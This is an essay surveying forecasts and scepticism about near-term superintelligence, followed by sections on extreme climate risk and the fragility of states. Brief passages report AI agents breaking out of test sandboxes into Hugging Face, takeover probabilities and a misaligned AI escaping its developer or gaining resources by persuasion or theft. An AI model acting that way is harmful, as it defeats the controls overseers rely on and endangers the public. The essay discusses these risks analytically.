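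*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, got a similar result. It tested six models on real tasks from the group's own work, and none of the models met the standard the group expects of an employee. The two models named in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

### Why AI research may be easier to automate than other jobs

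Patel accepts most of this and still expects superintelligence by 2030. He had argued for a year and a half that current models learn too poorly to replace most workers. He thinks they are still worse than people at almost everything, and says even GPT-6 can't edit his videos.

Patel expects superintelligence anyway because AI research, like mathematics, offers many targets that a computer can measure. The most obvious is how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which is what pre-training tries to improve. Researchers could also measure how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Even a narrow AI that was good at improving such scores might produce systems with broader abilities. Patel points to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Its inventors built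 it to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. He imagines automated researchers making as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that finding a good measure is most of the work, because a system can learn to raise its score without getting better at what the score is meant to track. Patel replied partly by citing a study he had funded on what improved pre-training between 2019 and 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the gain than better network designs, and that the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do that without expertise in any other field, so an AI that replaced them could presumably do it too.

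This is good evidence that AI could automate a large part of pre-training research, but weaker evidence that the results would extend to work like video editing, which GPT-6 still can't do for Patel even though it is strong in mathematics.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The most detailed forecasts of AI milestones come from the AI Futures Project, the small research group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. That meets the usual definition of superintelligence, though possibly only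 narrowly.

In 2026 the group's median dates for an Automated Coder moved as follows.

| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| 2 April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| 16 August | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April forecasts relied mainly on METR's measure. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year rather than three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays constant, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

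By August the group was less comfortable with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, their favourite, based on "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

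The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain above normal speed, uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. On these estimates, uplift reaches the Automated Coder level in May 2028.

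The forecast date depends heavily on current uplift, which is hard to measure. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of about 4, which brings the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives a date of May 2029.

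The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. However, all three extend recent growth into the future, so they would probably all be wrong if progress slowed. The group was still very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The biggest change in forecasts came on 10 November, in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had redacted most of its key evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the assessment that AI was already progressing 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. In August, the probability of this happening by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now forecast that a superhuman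 AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

They reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does pointed to late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work pointed to mid-2028. The group also ran its own simulation and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. Much of the evidence behind these methods comes from one company. A forecast that moved this far on one partly secret report could move back if the report proved misleading. The authors wrote quickly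 and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

All of these probabilities assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, though the authors want companies and governments to do so. For example, if the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 35%.

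Other forecasters have reached similar conclusions. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes, but Jurkovic works at METR and relies on the same assessment. The AI researcher Ege Erdil's estimate is more telling because his median date for full automation is 2040. He still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

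### Christiano's warning and a more cautious reading

Paul Christiano, who invented the method of training language models on human feedback, once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. Speaking as a private citizen in a November interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during development, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

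Christiano gives a lower probability that AI will actually take over. He puts it at about 10% for the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). If a takeover within the year would require the kind of superintelligence he describes, his one-year figures imply roughly a 30% chance that it would take over that same year once it was possible to build. He supports his view with a concrete scenario, but the probabilities are his own judgement, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

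Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sums up the warning as a meaningful risk of takeover within 6 to 12 months in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He takes it seriously but is more cautious about dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Assuming no attempt to slow down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028.

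He also distinguishes between several dates that people call a "timeline", including when an AI gains some ability, when humans can no longer change the outcome, and when everyone is dead. The AI Futures Project's dates are of the first kind.

Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. The past data are noisy, and when growth is exponential, a small change in its rate can shift the predicted date a lot. He therefore thinks a plan for superintelligence is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer.

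## The case that superintelligence is not near

Many people who follow AI closely expect superintelligence to take much longer than the AI Futures Project does. Their reasons differ, and answering one may not answer the others. Some, like the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think language models are the wrong kind of system. Others think the models are powerful but expect parts of human work to be hard to hand over to them, or expect AI research to get harder faster than AI can speed it up. Another reason for doubt, which doesn't depend on any opinion about AI, is that changes this large rarely happen within a few years.

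### What a four-year-old learns by looking

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI. He objects on technical grounds that language models learn mainly from text. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that these systems seem smart because they handle language well, but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

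LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his calculation in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and this is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. Each token takes about 3 bytes to store, so the total is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, which comes to about 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes, so by his estimate a young child has received about as much data through sight as the model has from text.

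The two totals are about the same, so the calculation doesn't show that models get too little data. It also compares bytes, though a byte of text usually holds far more useful information than a byte of vision. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes of visual data, enough to hold about 7,000 long novels, and learns almost nothing from it. Blind children grow up just as intelligent as other children without this visual data, though they learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement.

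LeCun's objection is more convincing as a point about the kind of data. People seldom write down what happens when a cup slides off a table, because every reader already knows. He wants to build "world models", which would predict the result of an imagined action from the current state of the world. A machine could plan with such a model by simulating several actions before choosing one. LeCun says almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their own actions. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models, so he has a financial interest in language models being a dead end, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in the opposite.

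By October, LeCun was allowing two exceptions, mathematics and software development. He said in Seoul that current AI otherwise only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). These exceptions are important because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. A system that couldn't load a dishwasher might still help engineers design a successor that learns from video, and Patel's prediction of superintelligence by 2030 depends on something like this happening. LeCun has a good case that a language model won't become a superintelligence just by getting bigger, but a weaker case that language models won't help people build some other kind of superintelligence.

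### Proofs, chess and missing ideas

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the result amazing but said it did not mean AGI had arrived.

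In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that Claude had a lot of help from tools that exist only in mathematics. One was Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Another was mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written in Lean, which hundreds of people or more had built over years. A doctor choosing a treatment or a manager choosing a strategy has no such checker. Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which many people thought would change the world.

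Deep Blue is a poor comparison in one respect, because it could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software, answers medical questions and drafts letters. Patel gives the example of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers first used the method on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same models are now useful in many other fields. But Marcus is right that automatic checking gives mathematics an advantage over other fields. He predicted this in 2024, and METR's November tests fit his prediction, since AI did worse on the work that no program could score.

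Marcus also thinks the people who forecast rapid progress have a bad record. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no answer. At the end of 2024 Marcus set ten challenges for AI, some of them within reach of ordinary people. By his count in September 2026, it had solved none or almost none of them. However, Marcus was judging his own challenges, and he made that count before the Riemann proof.

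Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence or even knows whether one is possible. If it is, he thinks it is many important innovations away, and making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. AI companies reply that their models will find the missing ideas themselves. Newport dismisses this as a story that futurists have been telling since the 1960s.

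But some machines now do AI research, which none did in I. J. Good's day. The lack of a known design is also less reassuring than in most kinds of engineering, because training produced a program that could discuss a contract and then debug a website when nobody knew how to write one. Early in 2026 the leading models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test that doesn't use language, and a reader who replied to Newport wrote that they had completely solved it by September. This suggests that a large gap in ability can close within months, though it doesn't show how many innovations are still missing.

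### The work between the tasks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI could matter as much as electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that it will take decades to transform the economy. They argue that invention, innovation and adoption each have their own speed limit. A new kind of language model is an invention, and a program that uses the model to review contracts is an innovation. Adoption happens when a law firm decides to use the program and its lawyers learn where it makes mistakes and reorganise their work around it. Even if the model improves every few months, law firms will therefore change more slowly.

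Narayanan applied similar reasoning to AI research in September 2026. Anthropic had published a chart of how far it had automated its work, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. Narayanan replied that people were conflating several things. A company can delegate a task to AI without fully automating it, and can automate every task in a process while people still run the process. Automating the whole process may not speed up progress, and faster progress need not lead to recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

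Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. In 2025 many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies have since reached that point, but they still need engineers. They release software only moderately faster, and he thinks it is unclear whether users are any better off.

He attributes this to what he calls interstitial tasks, which fall between the tasks people can specify. An engineer can ask an AI to repair a payment page, for example, but first someone has to notice that customers are leaving at that page and decide that this matters more than other problems. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to describe as a task, while people keep the work in between and limit the speed of the whole process. He adds that individual researchers have become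 more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI could worsen the slowdown if everyone uses similar models and gets similar ideas.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project disagree with almost all of this. They predict that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and they expect the resulting models to be so capable that today's judgements about what AI can't do will no longer matter. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that nobody has explained why AI couldn't learn to manage other AIs too. A company could pay managers to record themselves at work and train its next model on the recordings.

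That method would probably capture a good deal of management, because much of it is routine. It would work less well for problems that nobody has faced before, which are also part of what Narayanan means by interstitial work. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he says people are "very unlikely to leave those things to AI" because of unknown unknowns. This is a prediction about what people will choose, not a claim that AI could never do the work, and a company afraid of losing to a competitor might choose differently. Narayanan seems to recognise the danger, since he suggests that regulators should concentrate on AI development that runs in a closed loop without people.

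In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the normal-technology view correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He takes that possibility seriously but says he isn't losing sleep over it.

Slow adoption is less of a safeguard against extinction than against job loss. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test. LeCun blames the badly designed "sandboxes" that were supposed to contain them, and he may be right, but the harm still came during development. A misaligned superintelligence could likewise escape from the company that built it, even if law firms and other businesses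 were slow to adopt AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that designed a better version of itself overnight would still have no laboratory, bank account or legal authority. These limits could protect humanity even if self-improvement worked, but only while the AI couldn't obtain those things by persuasion or theft.

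### Why more AI researchers might not mean much faster research

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, agrees that AI is already improving AI but doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that such an explosion requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each improvement is larger than the last, and nothing is lost to friction, whereas he expects plenty of friction.

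A company with 10,000 AI agents can't easily put them all to work on one problem. Lambert asks readers to imagine a researcher who supervises three or four agents and gets a lot out of them. Some researchers could keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also alike, so many of them will try the same ideas. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *n* workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, the work goes faster by a factor of

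1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

| Number of agents | Speed-up if 90% of the work can be divided | Speed-up if 99% can be divided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 10,000 | 10.0 times | 99 times |

If 90% of the work can be divided among agents, going from 100 agents to 10,000 raises the speedup only from about nine times to ten. Lambert thinks the remaining 10% is mainly the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. If AI learned to choose experiments well, the 90% figure would no longer apply, and the limit might rise from ten times towards a hundred. Even a tenfold speedup would let a company make a decade's progress in a year. Amdahl's law limits the speedup, but the limit could still be high enough for superintelligence to arrive soon.

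Lambert's other main objection is that AI is good at improving one number at a time. A research agent can lower a model's error in predicting text, but researchers have long known that a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. In the later stages of training, he says, over 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job.

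Patel answers that methods built to improve narrow scores, such as the transformer and reasoning models, have proved useful far more widely. Lambert doesn't deny those gains, but he doubts that further improvement in the same scores will be as valuable, or that AI tuned to raise those scores will find the next fundamentally new approach.

Lambert also expects people to keep control of the research budget, because a large AI company spends billions of dollars on computing for research and its leaders will want to decide which projects receive it. He considers this a fairly small source of friction. Overall, he expects progress to look in hindsight more like a straight line than an exponential curve. METR's time horizon was still growing exponentially in November 2026, but he had also predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step.

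The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, adds that progress gets harder over time. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each later improvement takes more people, chips and money. If each improvement took twice as much research as the last, AI that doubled research output each time would only keep progress at the same speed. Naam thinks companies may need ever better AI just to maintain the present pace, and he calculates that the loop of AI improving AI is too weak to sustain itself.

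One of Naam's reasons, given on 27 September, was that there were no signs of acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. That is evidence of a real speed-up at one company, but it doesn't refute his point about harder ideas, because progress can double in speed once without continuing to accelerate. Naam says that he could turn out to be another forecaster who underestimated AI.

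### How much to doubt a very large change

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) begins with the general principle that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of one needs unusually good evidence. The people he affectionately calls crazy predict that AI will soon automate its own development, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will then rapidly transform the world. Together, these events would be the largest and fastest change in human history.

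How much the recent evidence about AI matters depends on the prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before looking at the specific evidence. Suppose two people agree that all this evidence is 20 times as likely if superintelligence is five years away as if it is not. The one who starts with a prior of 0.1% ends at about 2%, and the one who starts at 5% ends at 51%. Arguing about benchmarks would not reveal the source of their disagreement, which is their priors.

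The prior is hard to choose because predictions about AI have been wrong in both directions. LeCun says that throughout 70 years of work on AI, human-level intelligence has proved harder than researchers expected, and Musk's prediction for 2025 fits this pattern. But people have also underestimated particular achievements. Williams recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. This history therefore supports some doubt about predicted dates for AI that matches people at everything, but gives much less reason to doubt that AI will soon pass a given test.

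Williams sympathises with the sceptics but wants them to drop several old claims. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine text they have seen. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for a model to repeat. Another is that deep learning, the technology behind these models, is about to "hit a wall", a phrase from the title of a 2022 essay by Marcus. Marcus's present argument, that success in mathematics may not carry over to other work, doesn't depend on that claim.

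The doubts that remain are mostly about speed and scale. Williams argues that they could show, at most, that AI will improve itself more slowly than enthusiasts expect, that superintelligence will be less powerful or more uneven, and that society will take longer to change, but not that AI is developing in a different direction. Because none of these doubts is decisive, he thinks sceptics have to allow for being wrong, and that governments and companies should plan with that possibility in mind. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is undecided about an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" with or without one.

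Michael I. Jordan, one of the founders of modern machine learning, does not accept even that AI is heading toward superintelligence. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. As he summarises Hinton's argument, researchers have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make as many copies as they liked and combine what the copies learned, so that ability would grow exponentially. Jordan says that none of these steps is credible. The first is open to dispute, because the brain is still poorly understood. But copying is already routine, since AI companies run huge numbers of copies of the same model.

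### Five years, decades or never

"Superintelligence is not near" can mean that it won't arrive before 2031, that it will take most of the century, or that it will never arrive. Sceptics differ on which of these they mean as much as on their reasons.

| | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | At best, researchers will be on a good path to human-level AI, but not there yet | Within five years of April 2026 |
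| Marcus | AI will probably not be superhuman at all digital work | By the end of 2027 |
| Lambert | AI will keep improving, without a fast takeoff | The next few years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will transform the economy and society slowly | Over decades |
| Newport | Superintelligence may be impossible, and is many innovations away if it isn't | No date |

LeCun disagrees with anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030, but he disagrees less with someone who expects human-level AI in the late 2030s. Fortune (2025) reported his view that world models may take about a decade to mature, which would be around 2035. He expects superintelligence later than that. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that he answered "Possibly not in mine" when asked about it at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, apparently referring to his lifetime.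 He was 65, so this answer is compatible with superintelligence in the 2050s.

Lambert's view is closer to the enthusiasts' than the phrase "lossy self-improvement" suggests. He thinks AI could soon be able to replace most remote workers, which would meet a loose threshold for AGI, even if no intelligence explosion follows. When Narayanan and Kapoor say "decades", they mean AI's effects on society, not the arrival of any particular system. They don't forecast when superintelligence will arrive because they consider it "incoherent as usually conceptualized". But the usual definition is clear enough to test a machine against.

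In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says that machines are not superintelligent yet but "presumably" will be eventually. He has separate reasons for doubting that such a machine would kill everyone. If those reasons are wrong, researchers would still have to solve alignment, though a delay of 20 years would give them more time.

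## The case that climate change or social collapse comes first

Some people doubt that superintelligence should be humanity's main worry because they think climate change will do enormous harm sooner, or that society will break down before anyone finishes building a superintelligence. The claim about harm is much easier to support than the claim about breakdown, since a heatwave can kill tens of thousands of people without closing any chip factories.

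### Why the worst climate outcomes get little study

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) asked whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, and called the subject dangerously underexplored. Its lead author, Luke Kemp, studies extreme risks at the University of Cambridge. The paper defines extreme warming as 3°C or more above pre-industrial levels by 2100. Researchers had written much less about such warming than its likelihood justified, partly because the 2015 Paris Agreement had drawn their attention to 1.5°C and 2°C. Climate scientists also tend to avoid sounding alarmist, and they write their main international reports by consensus. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 included a dedicated discussion of extreme effects or of wider crises such as famine and conflict.

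Kemp and colleagues expect the main killers in a climate catastrophe to be famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects and similar animals. They cite an estimate that the chance of the top four maize-growing regions losing more than 10% of production in a given year rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. They also project that, if emissions and population growth are fairly high, 2 billion people will live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by about 2070. Only about 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

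These harms could also trigger or worsen one another. A cyclone might bring down power lines just before a heatwave, leaving people without fans or air conditioning. On a larger scale, a bad harvest could lead several governments to ban food exports. Prices would then rise in countries that import their food, and a weak government there might fall. Climate change could also make it harder to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

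Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that scientists should study catastrophic outcomes but deny that scientists neglect them. They found that the highest-emission scenarios, which many experts now think implausible, account for about half of the scenario mentions in recent UN assessments of climate impacts. The projection of 2 billion people in extreme heat uses a somewhat lower scenario, but it still assumes that the world in 2100 relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. On a high-emission path they consider more plausible, warming reaches 2.1°C to 3.5°C by 2100 and costs about 2% to 15% of the world's GDP. Even under pessimistic economic assumptions, average income more than doubles in most countries. They add that fear of catastrophe can do harm, as when predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s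 and 1970s encouraged forced sterilisation.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that high temperatures don't require the highest emissions, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected or emissions may continue for longer. They also distrust the economic projections, because the models leave out much of what *Climate Endgame* covers, including mass deaths and crises that spread from country to country. Even if average income doubled, people in a country whose government had fallen might not benefit.

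Their reply divides the risk into five layers: emissions, the climate's response, the resulting impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the layers are independent, the chance of catastrophe in at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Adding a layer raises this total, whereas adding a premise to Carlsmith's argument about AI lowers the probability of its conclusion. But the 1% risk per layer is only an illustration, and at 0.1% the total would be about 0.5%. A bad result in one layer also need not be a catastrophe, since very high emissions might do limited harm if the climate responded weakly.

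Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, support the research but worry that it will discourage people from acting by making climate change look unsolvable.

### Present damage and warming by 2100

The average temperature from January to September 2026 was about 1.47°C above the pre-industrial level, according to *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026) from the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency. A very strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, is temporarily adding to the heat, so the long-term average is lower. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates long-term warming at 1.3°C in 2024 and projects that it will pass 1.5°C around 2030.

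Climate Action Tracker, which assesses governments' climate policies, expects warming of 2.7°C by 2100 if present policies continue, with a range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C. The UN Environment Programme estimates 2.8°C, or 2.6°C if countries keep their current pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). If countries met every announced target, including promises to reach net zero emissions, Climate Action Tracker's estimate would fall to 1.9°C. The warming that *Climate Endgame* calls extreme is therefore above the central estimates but well within Climate Action Tracker's range for present policies.

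People are already dying from the effects of climate change. Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 and a catastrophic disaster in Nepal in August among the recent impacts. *El Niño to push 2026 among hottest years on record* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization has for the first time classed the expected health effects of extreme heat and El Niño as a health emergency. On some low-lying islands, "the collapse of habitability has already begun", according to a UN report quoted in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. Seawater is making fresh water there salty, and storm surges reach further inland.

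This may mean the end of an atoll nation, but no continent has yet suffered societal collapse. The fifty thousand deaths in Europe were a terrible loss, but they were fewer than one in 10,000 of its people, and its governments, hospitals and factories kept working.

Since 2015, solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to the UN summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, and have grown by about 0.8% a year since then. They were roughly level in 2025, but the figures are too uncertain to show that emissions have peaked. A peak would slow the warming, but the temperature will keep rising until emissions fall close to zero.

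### A tipping point in the Atlantic

Much of the fear of sudden disaster comes from tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change in part of the climate system sustains itself. One of the most studied is in the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries heat north. Warm, salty water flows near the surface towards Greenland and Iceland. There it loses heat to the air, becomes dense enough to sink and returns south at depth. Warmer air draws less heat from the water, while rain and melting ice make it less salty, so less of it sinks. The weakened current then brings less salt north, which weakens the sinking further. Beyond some point, this feedback could almost stop the circulation even if warming ended.

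A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) would chill north-western Europe and shift the tropical rains on which hundreds of millions of farmers depend. The current estimate is that it would begin at about 4°C of global warming, with an uncertainty range of 1.4°C to 8°C. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, argue that a single threshold may mean little because the speed of the change also matters. In their climate model, the circulation stayed stable up to 5.5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by only 0.5 parts per million (ppm) a year, but collapsed at about 2°C when carbon dioxide rose faster. Between 2024 and 2025, carbon dioxide rose by 2.8 ppm (潘, 2026, *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*), more than five times the rate in the slow simulation.

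Other researchers try to predict how far the circulation will weaken this century. Climate models disagree widely, projecting an average weakening of 32%, plus or minus 37 percentage points, for a middling emissions path. In April 2026 Valentin Portmann and co-authors narrowed the range by relying more on models that match observations, especially of surface salinity. They estimated a weakening of 51%, plus or minus 8 points, by the 2090s, according to To Vima. An earlier study, described in Caltech's *Atlantic Ocean Current Expected to Undergo Limited Weakening with Climate Change*, also used observations to correct the models but estimated only 18% to 43%.

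climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) notes that researchers generally use "collapse" to mean a weakening of about 80%. Neither study predicts that much weakening by 2100, though a circulation that had lost half its strength could already be past the point of no return.

In June 2026, 61 specialists met to discuss whether the Atlantic Ocean circulation could collapse. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* that the participants broadly agreed it will weaken, but not on whether it could pass a tipping point under realistic warming. Direct measurements cover only about 20 years, which is too short to separate a human effect from natural variation. The participants also judged that statistical warning signs aren't yet reliable enough to show that a tipping point is near, and that the evidence for total collapses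 in the distant past is weaker than scientists once thought. Since nobody can rule out a collapse, there is good reason to cut emissions. But these findings don't establish when one would happen, and even after tipping, the circulation would probably take decades or longer to run down.

### Inequality and the fall of states

Climate change would do more damage to a society that was already fragile. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp draws on the history of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years to argue that states tend to become fragile as they become unequal. He calls these states "Goliaths", hierarchies in which a few people dominate the rest and control their labour and energy. Early ones grew where rulers could seize stored grain, monopolise weapons and stop people from leaving. As elites take more of the wealth, ordinary people grow poorer, members of the elite fight over top positions,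 and corruption spreads. A drought, epidemic or invasion that the society might once have survived then brings it down.

Kemp doesn't think collapse was always bad for those who lived through it. After Rome fell, many people escaped taxes and forced labour, and their skeletons suggest they grew taller. He expects a modern collapse to be far worse because most people can no longer grow their own food, states have nuclear weapons, and nearly every country belongs to one connected system. He thinks self-destruction is the most likely outcome but says nobody can predict when it will happen.

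Records of past states suggest that they become more fragile with age. In *The Vulnerability of Aging States*, Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023) estimated the hazard rate for hundreds of premodern states, which is the chance that a state that has lasted until a given year will end in that year. The rate rose steeply over about the first two centuries of a state's life and then levelled off. But a state can end because a neighbour conquers it or one dynasty replaces another, while its farmers live much as before. The finding also doesn't show that inequality made older states more fragile.

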